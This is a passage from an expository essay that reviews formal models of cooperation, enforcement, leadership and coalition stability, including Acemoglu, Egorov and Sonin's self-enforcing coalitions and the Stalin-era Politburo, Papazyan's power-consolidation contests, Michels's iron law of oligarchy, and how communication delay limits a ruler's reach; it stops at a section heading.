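In the simulations, five players can each put 1 into a project that triples the money and splits it among the other four. If all contribute, each gains 2. Some players also pay 0.7 in advance into a fund that fines people. When the fund fines only those who don't contribute to the project, players who punish non-contributors individually do better than fund members and displace them. When it also fines those who don't pay into the fund, fund members take over and their regime is very stable. Each player then earns 1.3 instead of 2, about a third less, because of the payment to the fund.

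Both kinds of punishment emerge only if people can refuse to take part and earn a modest income alone (1 in this model). When free riders have ruined the project, players leave it. Once few participants remain, contributors can start again, and eventually one of these restarts includes enough punishers to last. If participation is compulsory, free riders take over permanently. The model therefore fits a fishing cooperative better than a state, whose inhabitants can rarely stay out.

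Theorists are still working on the second-order problem. Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment*, found that feedback from the state of the group can partly ease it under certain conditions. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) looks for such conditions when the return on contributions varies with the mix of strategies in the group.

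### A leader who lives on a tax

Hooper and colleagues propose paying one person to do all the monitoring. In a group of 20, if everyone monitored everyone else, the total cost would be 19 a round, while full cooperation gains the group only 20. A single leader could monitor all 20 members at a total cost of 1. The leader takes a share of what the group produces, so they have an interest in making people contribute.

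If members contribute and pay willingly, any tax between 2.5% and 50% leaves both the leader and the members better off than with no cooperation. If the leader first has to punish everyone into contributing and paying, the range narrows to between about 4% and 33%.

How the leader and the members divide the gain depends on competition for the job. If several people are willing to lead and the group picks whoever asks for the lowest tax, the tax falls until the leader earns no more than anyone else. With 20 members, this happens at a tax of 4.8%, and everyone gets about 0.9 a round. If nobody else can do the job, the leader can charge almost 50%, and then the members get next to nothing while the leader gets nearly 19 a round. Both arrangements are better for everyone than no cooperation, so both satisfy Tegmark's condition that handing over power is in everyone's interest.

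The competitive tax is lower in larger groups because more people share the leader's pay. With five members, it would be 10.4%. Leaders can charge more when a revolt is costly, when members have learned skills that are useful only under the current leader, or when one candidate is much better at monitoring than the rest.

Hooper and colleagues found some support for their model in accounts of Inuit whaling. In nineteenth-century northern Alaska, crews of seven to ten men hunted bowhead whales of around ten tonnes under a chief who directed the hunt and managed the sharing of the meat. The Mackenzie Inuit drove much smaller beluga whales into shallow water from one-man kayaks. Each hunter kept what he harpooned, so there was little opportunity to free-ride, and leaders had a much smaller role. The Alaskan crews were small, so the kind of task may matter as much as group size.

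The model assumes that a leader who collects the tax will also do the monitoring. Once everyone contributes, a leader could stop checking and keep the money. An experiment discussed later, *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game*, gives leaders a reason to punish by letting them keep whatever they don't spend on punishment.

### What keeps an enforcer honest

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* (2020), the enforcer needs an incentive to punish. They compare a group of k + 1 producers with a group of k producers and one enforcer. Each producer chooses an effort x, which lowers the producer's own payoff by x and raises the payoff of every other member, including the enforcer, by f(x). The enforcer can give up y to reduce a producer's payoff by g(y). The game repeats forever with discount factor δ, and everyone sees everything that happens. They look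 for the equilibrium that supports the most effort.

Without an enforcer, the best the group can do is to stop cooperating for good if anyone cheats. This is community enforcement, and it supports effort up to the point where

x = δk f(x).

With an effective enforcer, the best equilibrium punishes a cheat once, as harshly as the enforcer is willing to, and then everyone goes back to work. Cooperation collapses only if the enforcer fails to punish. The limits are now

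x = g(y) and y = [δ/(1 − δ)] k f(x).

The larger factor δ/(1 − δ) appears because the enforcer takes a one-time loss to punish but benefits from cooperation in every later period. A producer deciding whether to cheat under community enforcement weighs the effort of working in every period against those same benefits.

The enforcer punishes a cheat only for the sake of future cooperation. If the producers also stopped working, they would take away the enforcer's reward along with the cheat's, so he would punish less. When punishing lowers the cheat's payoff by at least as much as the enforcer's, the group does best to leave producers' offences entirely to the enforcer. When punishment is less effective, the group does better to add some community enforcement, such as a period in which the cheat works while the others hold back.

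The table shows calculations for an invented example with 11 members and f(x) = √x. An effective enforcer spends 1 to inflict a loss of 1, and a weak one spends 2 to inflict the same loss.

| Arrangement | Effort per producer | Payoff per producer | Enforcer's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.2, no enforcer | 4 | 16 | – | 176 |
| δ = 0.2, effective enforcer | 6.25 | 16.25 | 25 | 187.5 |
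| δ = 0.2, weak enforcer | 4.6 | 14.7 | 21.5 | 168.8 |
| δ = 0.3, no enforcer | 9 | 21 | – | 231 |
| δ = 0.3, effective enforcer | 18.4 | 20.2 | 42.9 | 244.9 |

At a discount factor of 0.2, appointing an effective enforcer makes everyone better off, as Tegmark supposes, though the producers gain very little. A weak enforcer raises effort, but not enough to offset the loss of a producer. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove more generally that an enforcer raises cooperation if members are patient enough, the group is large enough or punishment is effective enough.

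At a discount factor of 0.3, total welfare, the standard Acemoglu and Wolitzky use, still rises. But ten of the eleven members are worse off than before, because they work twice as hard and much of the benefit goes to the enforcer, who doesn't produce. All eleven would agree to have an enforcer if they drew lots for the job, because each could expect 22.3 on average, but ten would refuse if everyone knew in advance who would get it.

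The enforcer stays honest because his income depends on cooperation, which depends on the producers' trust. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that a chain of enforcers could work the same way, with each level punishing the one below and only the top level answering to the producers. The threat of losing the producers' trust can also stop enforcers from robbing them, if people can see a robbery as easily as a failure to punish.

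Withdrawing effort also avoids the second-order problem, because a producer who stops working saves effort by doing so. Other ways of restraining an enforcer, such as testifying against him or organising a protest, take effort that each citizen would rather leave to others. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) includes this kind of free-riding in a model of how the public responds to anti-democratic behaviour.

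However, the threat of collapse may not survive a joint deviation. Once the enforcer has failed, all the members would be better off if they agreed to forget the failure and start again. The threat is still subgame perfect, because nobody gains by going back to work alone. Community enforcement has the same weakness. In practice a group would probably replace a bad enforcer instead of giving up on cooperation, which brings back the question of how many people are willing and able to do the job.

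Specialised enforcement is less vulnerable to mistakes. Under community enforcement, one producer's error can end cooperation, but with a specialised enforcer, a producer must make an error and then the enforcer must make one too. If each error happens 1% of the time, the risk falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

### How much people need to know about one another

Because nobody in a large group sees everything, Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider a population that splits at random each period into small groups of producers and enforcers. If people know only what happened in their current partners' most recent encounters, community enforcement supports exactly as much cooperation as it would if everyone saw everything. The same is true of specialised enforcement, provided it can sustain enough effort. A cheat's next partners already know what happened, so the consequences begin immediately.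 In this model, improving communication beyond this point does not increase cooperation.

The comparison changes if people see only their own encounters and a random selection of others. Distrust of cheats then spreads faster than distrust of enforcers, because people lose faith in an enforcer only if they see both the offence and the failure to punish it. Slow news therefore puts specialised enforcement at a disadvantage to community enforcement, which faster news would remove. Even when news is slow, specialised enforcement supports more cooperation if punishment is effective enough or people are patient enough.

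The best arrangement also depends on who has the information. If enforcers know everything that has happened, as a police force with shared records might, and punishment is effective, leaving punishment to them is again best, at least among arrangements in which producers don't single out individuals. Acemoglu and Wolitzky constructed a case where producers know more than enforcers and a "three strikes" rule does better, but it raises effort only from 493.827 to 493.830. They add that technology letting each enforcer watch more encounters has the same effect as more effective punishment, so better vertical communication pushes a group towards specialised enforcers.

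### Leaders in growing groups

These models compare groups with and without an enforcer, but they don't show how a group changes from one kind to the other. *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership* (Powers and Lehmann, 2014) simulates that change on 50 patches of land that can each support about 20 people at first. Everyone inherits a preference for or against having a leader, and those in favour follow a leader picked at random from among themselves. A group may produce a surplus, for instance by building an irrigation system. The leader keeps part of the surplus and so has more children, and the rest allows the group to grow.

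Powers and Lehmann assume that larger groups have more difficulty producing a surplus, and that a leader reduces this difficulty. Their parameters imply the following chances of success.

| Group size | With a leader | Without, if leaders help a little | Without, if leaders help a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 67% | 14% |
| 40 | 67% | 45% | 2% |
| 80 | 45% | 20% | 0.03% |

When leaders help a lot, a preference for having leaders spreads through the population without coercion, and the average group grows from about 40 people to about 80. When leaders help only a little, people remain leaderless because followers have to give up part of the surplus, even though a leader would improve their chances at every group size.

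Followers lose their alternatives in two ways. First, groups with leaders grow and crowd out leaderless people on the same patch. Leaderless life stops being viable if surpluses can support many extra people. If they can support only a few, hierarchies form but don't last. Second, followers who move to another patch may die on the way. When moving is safe, followers leave greedy leaders, and leaders come to share most of the surplus. When a fifth of those who move die, followers tolerate greedier leaders, who keep more of the surplus. Powers and Lehmann call this voluntary because tolerant followers do better than those who leave, but by then the alternatives have become much worse.

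This result supports the growth claim through a mechanism Tegmark doesn't mention. Safer travel makes it easier to leave, so leaders have to share more of the surplus, and groups that receive more of it grow larger. Better transport could therefore make hierarchies both larger and less despotic, although the model has only one level of leadership and groups of fewer than 100 people.

The advantage of having a leader is an assumption in that model. In *From disorganised equality to efficient hierarchy*, Perret, Hart and Powers (2020) tried to derive it from the time a group takes to agree. Each person starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. One person at a time speaks to 30 listeners, who move towards the speaker's opinion. The group has agreed when the opinions are close enough together. Leaders have an influence of 0.75 and followers 0.25, which makes a leader 81 times as likely to speak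 as any one follower.

In a model by Perret and colleagues, larger groups took longer to agree, but the time rose much more slowly with size if there were a few leaders. They then let influence evolve in groups that gained from being large but lost resources for every discussion they held. The groups grew from around 50 people to several hundred and developed a few influential members and many who were easily persuaded, even though leaders could steer decisions in their own favour and so got more of the proceeds. Hierarchy didn't evolve when decisions weren't urgent or when influence brought too large a share, because then everyone did better by trying to lead.

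This too depends heavily on the assumption that a listener moves towards the speaker in proportion to the difference in their influence. A follower moves halfway towards a leader's opinion but only 1% of the way towards another follower's. If equals listened to each other more readily, they would agree faster and need leaders less. The leaders in this model can also only persuade, not punish, so they don't yet form a power hierarchy.

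In *Hierarchical Network Formation Games*, Cisneros-Velarde and Bullo (2020) model authority as a network of links between superiors and subordinates. They show that several kinds of hierarchy can be equilibria among agents who start out identical. However, every agent's payoff includes a reward for rank, so the model doesn't explain why being at the top is valuable.

### Order without a ruler

People have also kept order without handing power to anyone. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite medieval Maghribi traders, who policed their overseas agents through their own community, and twentieth-century ranchers and landowners in Shasta County, California, who relied on informal norms. In both groups, people who knew that someone had cheated could refuse to deal with them. The economic historian Avner Greif compared the Maghribis with their rivals in Genoa, who relied more on public institutions, and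 argued that the Genoese system proved more efficient as opportunities for trade grew.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected many other cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Sigmund and colleagues report that users of mountain meadows, irrigation systems and inshore fisheries set up and paid for their own enforcement. In the arrangements that lasted, the monitors were users or answered to the users, and penalties usually started small and rose with repeated offences.

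Ostrom's cases show that a group can do without a ruler, but not that it can do without enforcers. A guard hired by farmers has power over any one farmer, but the farmers together have power over the guard, so nobody is at the top, as in Hurwicz's circle of guards.

Irrigation is a useful test because it is Powers and Lehmann's example of a task that calls for a leader. Hooper and colleagues describe a review by the anthropologist Timothy Earle, who found that households can build very large irrigation systems piece by piece and maintain them without central management. A powerful leader seemed necessary only for defence, allocating water and settling disputes, which are mostly tasks where people's interests conflict.

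Self-government is also harder when a problem extends beyond the group that makes the decisions. *Punishment institutions selected and sustained through voting and learning* shows that people can adopt costly punishment by vote, but that the punishment is at risk when the group that votes is larger or smaller than the group that shares the public good. A village may have little reason to pay for policing a river if most of the benefit goes to villages downstream.

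### Whether cheap communication can replace the centre

If communities can keep order when news spreads well, easier communication might make enforcers unnecessary. Two of the models support this. Perret and colleagues found that hierarchy disappeared when each speaker could reach enough listeners, because leaderless groups then agreed quickly. In the model of Hooper and colleagues, easier monitoring raises the group size at which leaders replace leaderless cooperation.

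But the effect has limits. With the numbers used earlier, a lone monitor comes out ahead in groups of up to 13 people. Cutting the cost of monitoring by nine-tenths raises the maximum to 41, and making it free raises it only to 54, because the monitor still has to punish people. Someone who learns at once that a stranger has cheated may still not want to be the one to confront him. Cheaper monitoring also helps leaders, because it reduces the lowest tax that covers their costs.

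Reputation can spare people the burden of punishing cheats if they can refuse to deal with them. That works for trade, but not for a public good such as defence, which protects cheats along with everyone else. Reputation also depends on honest reports. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite research showing that very harsh community punishments, such as permanent exclusion, discourage people from reporting offences. Temporary exclusion is milder, but it gives people less reason to keep quiet.

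Some recent work tests reputation among AI agents, which can exchange messages very easily. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies self-interested agents that judge one another through open-ended gossip instead of numerical scores. It points out that cooperation in an earlier model of this kind depended on favourable starting conditions, and that another model included some altruistic agents from the start.

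Numerical ratings need less interpretation, but somebody has to decide what they measure and how to update them. On an online marketplace, buyers and sellers supply the reports, while the company that runs the site usually makes these decisions and can also punish a seller by removing them.

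## Models of coalitions that seize or lose power

A ruler who depends on his subordinates, as Myerson's ruler depends on his captains, can also lose power to them. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) cites a count by the political scientist Milan Svolik that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. A coup usually takes several people, so a ruler can be overthrown even when the hierarchy is a Nash equilibrium, which requires only that no agent can gain by deviating alone.

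### Private talk makes more groups possible

Suppose a ruler has three generals. He can defeat any one of them, but any two could defeat him and would be richer afterwards. The generals will keep obeying only while no two of them can plan a revolt. To plan one, two generals must each find out that the other is willing and agree on a time, without the ruler hearing of it.

Better private communication makes more such groups feasible. A general who can speak safely with two people can join three different conspiracies, one with each of them and one with both, while a general who can speak safely with ten people can join 1,023.

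Caskurlu and colleagues describe agents on a map, each of whom can gather everyone within a certain distance, such as the range of a wireless signal. The agents choose among resources that get worse with use. If the agents stand in a line and only unbroken stretches can act together, a stable arrangement always exists when the resources are identical. If the groups are circles on a map, there may be no stable arrangement, even with just two identical resources.

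However, more possible conspiracies don't necessarily lead to more successful ones, because a conspirator also has to consider what his partners will do to him after they win.

### Ruling groups without binding promises

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2007), in *Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies*, whose journal version followed in 2008, built a model around that question. Each member i of a ruling group has a fixed amount of power γ_i, which might stand for troops, money or votes. Everyone knows these amounts. Writing γ(X) for the total power of a group X, a subgroup Y can expel the rest of X if

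γ(Y) > αγ(X),

where α is the winning threshold, at least 1/2 and less than 1. Under majority rule, α is 1/2. Members who are out of the group get nothing and can't return, and those who remain share the income in proportion to their power. Nobody can make a binding promise, so two members who expel a third may then turn on each other.

A coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup is able and willing to expel the rest. Acemoglu and colleagues define this recursively. A single person is self-enforcing, and a larger group is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it is both self-enforcing and strong enough to expel the rest. One can therefore check single people first, then pairs, then groups of three, and so on. As in coalition-proof equilibrium, a plot counts only if the plotters could stay together afterwards.

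If a group isn't self-enforcing, several of its subgroups may be able to take over and hold together. The subgroup with the least total power does so, because that gives each of its members the largest share. Acemoglu and colleagues call this subgroup the ultimate ruling coalition. They also describe a game in which members propose and vote on expulsions, and show that its subgame-perfect equilibria lead to the same coalition.

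The table applies the definition under majority rule.

| Members' powers | Power needed to win | Self-enforcing subgroup able to win | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | More than 6 | None | All three stay |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | More than 11 | 3, 4, 5 | The others expel the strongest |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | More than 11.5 | 4, 7, 10 | The others expel the weakest |
| 3, 4, 5, 10, 20 | More than 21 | None | All five stay |

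A pair of unequal members is never self-enforcing, because the stronger one can expel the weaker. In the first group, any two members could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker. The weaker one therefore refuses, and all three stay.

In the second group, the members with 3, 4 and 5 hold 12 of the 22 units of power, so together they can expel the member with 10. This is safe for them because they already know that the three of them will stay together. The strongest member can't find allies to prevent this because he has more power than any two of the others combined, so any one or two partners would expect him to turn on them.

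The third group is similar, but the result is different. The members with 2, 4 and 7 have enough power to expel the strongest, but the one with 7 would then be stronger than the other two together, so they leave the strongest member alone. The members with 4 and 7 can safely side with him, since their combined 11 exceeds his 10, and the three of them expel the member with 2.

In the group of five, the strongest member has 20 and the others have 22 between them. They could expel him, but the next strongest, who has 10, knows from the second example that the other three would then expel him too. No smaller group that includes the member with 20 is safe either, because he would dominate it. So all five stay as long as none of them dies. If the strongest dies, the three weakest expel the member with 10. If anyone else dies, even the weakest, the member with 20 has more than half of the remaining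 power and can rule alone.

More power doesn't always make a member safer. If three members have power of 3, 4 and 5, then, ignoring exact ties, a fourth stays if he has between 1 and 5, is expelled if he has between 5 and 12, and rules alone if he has more than 12. If he has 10, he would be better off giving up more than half of his power, provided he could do so visibly and permanently. With 4.5, he would join the members with 3 and 4 in expelling the one with 5.

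### Groups of 1, 3, 7 and 15

If the members are nearly equal and the majority rules, the size of a self-enforcing coalition must be one less than a power of two, such as 3, 7 or 15. A pair fails because one member is always slightly stronger and can expel the other. Three members hold together because any two who expelled the third would be left as a pair. A group of four, five or six fails because three of its members can expel the others and then hold together. A group of seven holds together because a majority needs at least four members, and groups of four, five and six all fail.

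Adding or removing one member makes a self-enforcing coalition unstable, even when its members differ in strength. If someone joins, either the old members together are stronger than the newcomer and can expel him, or he is stronger than all of them together and can expel them. Whoever wins is self-enforcing, so the enlarged coalition isn't. If someone leaves, the remaining members aren't self-enforcing either. If they were, adding that person back would create an unstable coalition, but the original coalition was stable.

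Egorov and Sonin also consider a club of oligarchs who have exactly one vote each and need a strict majority to exclude anyone. A pair is stable in that club because neither member can outvote the other, and the stable sizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A tiny difference between members therefore changes every stable size above one, which makes the exact sizes hard to take literally. The more robust conclusion is that a ruling group can be large without a dominant member, provided each possible plot would lead to another.

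A rule that makes expulsion harder can shrink the group. Suppose the members with 3, 4 and 5 units of power raise the winning threshold from 50% to 58%. The two weakest together hold 7 of the 12 units, or 58.3%, so they can still expel the strongest. After that, the stronger of the two would hold only 4 of the remaining 7 units, or 57%, which is too little to expel the other. The two can therefore trust each other, and they expel the strongest member. Binding promises between them would have the same effect at a threshold of 50%.

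### Who can meet without whom

Acemoglu and colleagues let any group form if it has a reason to, which assumes that its members can always find and talk to one another. If we change that assumption in their examples, private talk doesn't always weaken the strongest member.

Suppose the three weaker members of the group with powers 3, 4, 5 and 10 can never meet without the strongest, perhaps because he has spies in every office. They then cannot plot against him, nobody will join him in a smaller group, and all four stay. Once the three can talk in private, they expel him, so in this case better horizontal communication removes the person at the top.

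When the member with 20 is added, the other four have enough power to expel him, but the member with 10 normally refuses to join because he fears the three weakest. If those three can't meet without him, he has no reason to fear them, so he joins them and the four expel the member with 20. The strongest member is therefore safer when the three weakest can plot against the second strongest. A ruler who wants to control communication has to consider both which groups his rivals could still form and which of those groups they would trust.

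### Stalin's Politburo

Acemoglu and colleagues use the group of five to interpret the struggle after Stalin's death in 1953. As Egorov and Sonin retell it, Stalin has a power of 20 and Lavrentiy Beria, who had long run the secret police, has 10. Nikita Khrushchev, Georgy Malenkov and Nikolai Bulganin have 3, 4 and 5. The five stay together while Stalin lives. After his death, the three weakest remove Beria, as actually happened within months.

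The example shows how a group could tolerate a feared colleague for years and then suddenly turn on him. It also fits the conclusion of the historians Yoram Gorlizki and Oleg Khlevniuk, whom Egorov and Sonin cite, that in the last decade of his rule even Stalin needed temporary coalitions before he could act.

But nobody measured the five men's power, and the result depends on the numbers chosen. The model also implies that the three survivors would form a stable group, but Malenkov lost the premiership in 1955, and by the end of 1958 Khrushchev had pushed both him and Bulganin out of the leadership. The model can't attribute this to growth in Khrushchev's power, because it takes each member's power as fixed.

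In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, nobody helps to expel a colleague if he would be the next victim himself, so a ruling group shrinks to its final size in one step. Stalin's own rise is harder to explain this way, because his allies repeatedly made the mistake of helping him defeat colleagues and were later defeated themselves. After Lenin died in 1924, seven men shared the leadership. Stalin first allied with Kamenev and Zinoviev against Trotsky. He then broke with those two and defeated them with the help of Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, while Trotsky stayed out of it. Trotsky was removed next, and by 1930 Stalin had also turned on his three remaining allies.

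### When the stronger side may lose

Polborn and Polborn (2025) use this episode in *Power Consolidation* to motivate a model in which fights have uncertain outcomes. As in Myerson's battles, a side with power a defeats a side with power d with probability a^s/(a^s + d^s), so a larger s favours the stronger side. The model has three members, and the winners of the first fight may then fight each other.

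Whenever s is above 1, the stronger member of a pair gains by fighting, because his chance of winning everything is larger than his share in peace. So once fighting starts among three people, it ends with one ruler. The table shows expected shares for members with powers 3, 4 and 5.

| Plan | Member | Share in peace | Expected share if s = 2 | Expected share if s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 attack 3 | 4 | 33% | 35% | 10% |
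| 4 and 5 attack 3 | 5 | 42% | 55% | 90% |
| 3 and 4 attack 5 | 3 | 25% | 24% | 5% |
| 3 and 4 attack 5 | 4 | 33% | 42% | 92% |

When s is 2, the two strongest members both gain by attacking the weakest, although they know they will fight each other later. The member with strength 4 accepts the risk because he has a 39% chance of winning the second fight. This kind of gamble could explain the behavior of some of Stalin's allies without assuming they were foolish.

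When s is 10, the stronger side nearly always wins, as in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. Neither plan in the table benefits both partners, so no two members would agree to either beforehand. But Polborn and Polborn also let one member start a fight alone. Suppose the member with 4 attacks the one with 5. The weakest member then has a 5% chance of winning in the end if he helps the attacker and about a 1% chance if he stays out. He therefore helps, and the attacker's expected share rises from 33% to 92%.

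The group of 3, 4 and 5 was the basic example of a stable coalition, and its stability depended on the weakest member's refusal to join a plot. That refusal no longer keeps the group stable if someone else can start the fight. Polborn and Polborn find that every group of three is unstable for most values of s. Stable groups of three exist only for some intermediate values, and only if all three members differ substantially in power.

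This also limits what a ruler can achieve by preventing private talk, because the middle member can attack without prior agreement and only has to guess correctly which side the weakest will choose. Polborn and Polborn assume that a member who holds back can expect lasting peace. If members instead fear that someone else will attack first, they may have even more reason to start a fight.

### Rivals who build up power

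Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, leaves coalitions aside and lets power itself change. There are N contestants, who may be individuals, families or organised groups. In each period they compete for a prize of 1. If contestant i has power x_i, between zero and some cap, the probability of winning is

p_i = e^(λx_i) / (e^(λx_1) + … + e^(λx_N)).

In this contest function, the result depends on differences in power, and the parameter λ sets how much those differences matter. At λ = 0 everyone has the same chance of winning, and as λ rises the strongest contestant becomes almost certain to win. Power decays over time unless its holder replaces it, and building it faster makes each further unit harder to build. Each contestant lives for one period and leaves the remaining power to an heir.

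A little more power raises a contestant's chance of winning at a rate of λp(1 − p), where p is the current chance of winning. This rate is greatest when p is 1/2 and falls towards zero when victory or defeat is nearly certain. Closely matched rivals therefore keep building up power, and since they all do so, none gets ahead. Papazyan calls this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in place. A contestant who is far behind gains little from a small increase in power and may give up. This discouragement effect also lets a leader who is far ahead relax.

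With three contestants, the starting positions can decide the outcome. If all three start close together, they race each other to the cap and stay equal. If one starts far ahead, the other two give up and the leader becomes a dictator. If two start close together and well ahead of the third, they race each other to the cap and form a two-member oligarchy.

Whether equality at the cap is stable also depends on the number of contestants. Among N equals, each has a 1/N chance of winning, and the gain from a little more power is λ(N − 1)/N². Equality at the cap is stable only if this gain exceeds c, the cost of replacing the last unit of power that decays. In one of Papazyan's simulations, λ is 4 and the other settings make c equal to 0.3. The gain is 1 for two contestants, 0.64 for five, 0.306 for 12 and 0.284 for 13, so equality at the cap is stable for up to 12 contestants and unstable for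 13 or more. In the larger group, each contestant faces so much combined competition that the gain from keeping up is less than the cost.

A dictator, by contrast, needs more power as the population grows, because powerless people still have a small chance of winning in this model and their combined chance grows with their number. With the same parameter values and only two contestants, a dictator who has discouraged the other settles at a power of about 0.6, where the cap is 1. With six or more contestants, the dictator stays at the cap. Without a cap, the dictator's power would rise with the logarithm of the population, to about 1.8 among 100 contestants and 4.1 among a million, and the dictator would still win 92% of the time at each size.

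Papazyan proves that if the cap is high enough, dictatorships can remain stable at any population size, and so can oligarchies with few enough members. With these numbers, the paper's stability condition allows at most 12 oligarchs, although its printed formula for the limit gives 26. If the cap stayed at 1, even dictatorship would become unstable above 614 contestants.

Papazyan concludes that large societies inevitably become unequal unless someone intervenes. That is stronger than the model supports, because people can also be equal when nobody holds any power. This equality is stable if the gain λ(N − 1)/N² is no larger than the cost of a first unit of power, which is 0.75 in the example. The condition holds for four or more contestants, and by a wider margin as the population grows. Among 20 people, someone would need to acquire about a third of the maximum power before adding more became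 worthwhile. Among 1,000 people, with the cap on power removed, they would need about 1.1, which is more than the old maximum. Papazyan lists equality at zero power as a possible stable outcome, but the main result concerns only equality at the cap.

The gain from power shrinks in a larger population because more people compete for the same prize. In an extension of the model, the prize can grow with the population, and equality can survive in large societies if the prize grows fast enough. With constant costs, growth in proportion to the population is enough, provided the prize per person is sufficiently large. The fixed-prize result therefore fits a fight over one throne or one oil field better than a society whose income rises with its population.

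Patience also matters, because equality at the cap becomes the only stable outcome if contestants care enough about the distant future. Papazyan doesn't think this case offers much insight, but it is an exception that applies to dynasties or organisations that plan far ahead.

### The narrow corridor

Papazyan's model extends one by Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, who set out their theory in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) and later put it in mathematical form. In their model, the state and its elites compete with civil society. If the two sides start out closely matched, competition makes both stronger and keeps them in balance. The corridor is the range of starting points from which this happens. Outside it, the weaker side gives up and the stronger one dominates.

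One of Acemoglu and Robinson's main conclusions is that the strongest states develop in competition with a strong society. A dictator who faces no serious rival has less reason to build up power, as in the two-contestant example, where the dictator settles at 0.6 while equals would each reach 1. In Papazyan's model, this holds for two contestants but not for many. As the number of contestants rises, the corridor narrows and disappears, while the dictator grows as strong as the cap allows. Acemoglu and Robinson also assumed that powerful contestants have a cost advantage, but Papazyan shows that power can become concentrated without one.

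Much of this disagreement comes from how the two models count contestants. Treating civil society as one player assumes that millions of people can already act together, which takes a great deal of horizontal communication. Papazyan's contestants never coordinate, so their combined pressure on a dictator is only the sum of many small individual chances. They all know how powerful everyone else is, but they have no use for messages because they can't form alliances.

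Equality therefore depends on the number of separate contestants, which can be far smaller than the population. With the numbers used above, 24 individuals can't sustain equality at the cap, but four organised groups of six could sustain it with one another. Communication that helps people form such groups could therefore restore the balance lost when the population grew. Each group would still have to stay united, and the model doesn't cover who would rule inside it.

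### The iron law of oligarchy

The sociologist Robert Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that every large organisation comes under the control of a few leaders, however democratic its members' ideals. He called this the iron law of oligarchy. His main example was the German Social Democratic Party, the first socialist party with a million members, to which he had belonged from 1902 to 1907.

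Michels's argument, in the extracts reprinted as *Oligarchy* (1970), begins with the need to delegate. A party of ten thousand can't debate every decision, so its members elect delegates. At first they control these delegates tightly. Among Italian farm workers, the head of a league needed four-fifths of the votes, and a negotiator had to carry a written authority signed by every member. Some early English unions chose delegates by rotation or by lot. But as the work became harder, it required legal knowledge, public speaking and experience, so members could no longer take turns.

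The organisation then trained specialists. The German party had run a school for officials in Berlin since 1906. Of its 141 students in the 1910–11 figures, 52 were already experienced employees of the movement, 49 got a job in it as soon as they finished, and 40 had to return to manual work. Michels thought such schools unintentionally widened the distance between leaders and members. The leaders knew more than the members, stayed in office from habit and came to make decisions on their own. The members kept the formal right to remove the leaders but could no longer supervise them.

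Papazyan presents the new model as a foundation for this law, but its explanation differs from Michels's. Michels's leaders gain power because members need their skills, which is closer to the models in which a group appoints a leader. Papazyan's oligarchs win a contest that most people have given up, and the model contains no delegation, expertise or chain of command. It can therefore support Michels's prediction, but it doesn't test his explanation. Perret and colleagues came closer to that explanation when they modelled the time groups take to agree.

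The iron law itself is also unsettled. Papazyan quotes the sociologist Darcy Leach, who wrote in 2005 that scholars still had no consensus on whether, or under what conditions, it holds. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) criticizes Michels but accepts that large parties tend to come under the control of their professional staff. A tendency is much easier to defend than an iron law, especially when the main evidence comes from one party.

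Michels thought better communication wouldn't help, though some of his reasons are out of date. He pointed out that ten thousand people couldn't gather often enough in one place, and that no speaker could make himself heard by such a crowd. Microphones and online meetings have removed both obstacles, but people's time is still limited. If each of ten thousand members spoke for one minute, the meeting would last almost seven days without a break.

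Members can vote online without speaking, but someone still has to decide what they vote on and prepare the information they need. Michels listed a widely read party press, along with a large membership and a full treasury, among the conditions under which members lose direct control. A newspaper lets a few leaders address every member at once but gives most members little chance to reply or to talk to one another.

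## Models of how large a hierarchy can grow

Most of the models so far take the number of members as given or deal with groups no larger than a village. Supporting the claim that better communication makes hierarchies larger also requires knowing what limits their size and whether faster messages and transport remove that limit. Distance is an obvious candidate, because a ruler can't punish a revolt before hearing about it.

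### Distance and delay

An invented example shows how delay limits a ruler's reach. A provincial governor gets b a day for obeying. If he disobeys, for instance by keeping the taxes he collects, he gets b + g a day for T days, until troops arrive and end his income for good. With a daily discount factor δ, obeying is worth b/(1 − δ) and disobeying is worth (b + g)(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ). He therefore obeys if

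δ^T ≥ g/(b + g).

Suppose b and g are both 1 and δ is 0.99. The governor then obeys as long as punishment would arrive within 68 days. If he gains more from disobeying, so that g is 4, the limit falls to 22 days. Troops can set out only after a report reaches the capital, so if both travel 50 km a day, the ruler can hold provinces up to 1,700 km away in the first case and 550 km in the second.

With a telegraph, the report arrives at once, but the troops still have to march. The two distances double to 3,400 km and 1,100 km, so the area within reach quadruples. Faster messages would not extend it further, because marching now accounts for all the delay. Moving the troops by rail at 500 km a day would raise the larger distance to 34,000 km, which is more than the roughly 20,000 km between the farthest points on Earth. The same formula applies to light-speed signals between stars, a case discussed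 later.

These distances depend heavily on how much the governor cares about the future. At a daily discount factor of 0.99, income a year away is worth less than 3% of income today. That factor might describe a governor who has a 1% chance of losing his post each day whatever he does. At a factor of 0.9998, a discount rate of about 7% a year, the limit rises from 68 days to more than nine years, and a ruler with messengers on foot could hold the whole planet. Delay is therefore a serious limit mainly for hierarchies whose members don't expect to keep their positions for long.

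If the troops win with probability q, and a governor who defeats them keeps his gains forever, the condition becomes qδ^T ≥ g/(b + g). When b equals g, a 60% chance of winning cuts the limit from 68 days to 18, and if the chance is below 50%, the governor rebels however patient he is, even if the troops could arrive the same day.

### Delegation in place of fast messages

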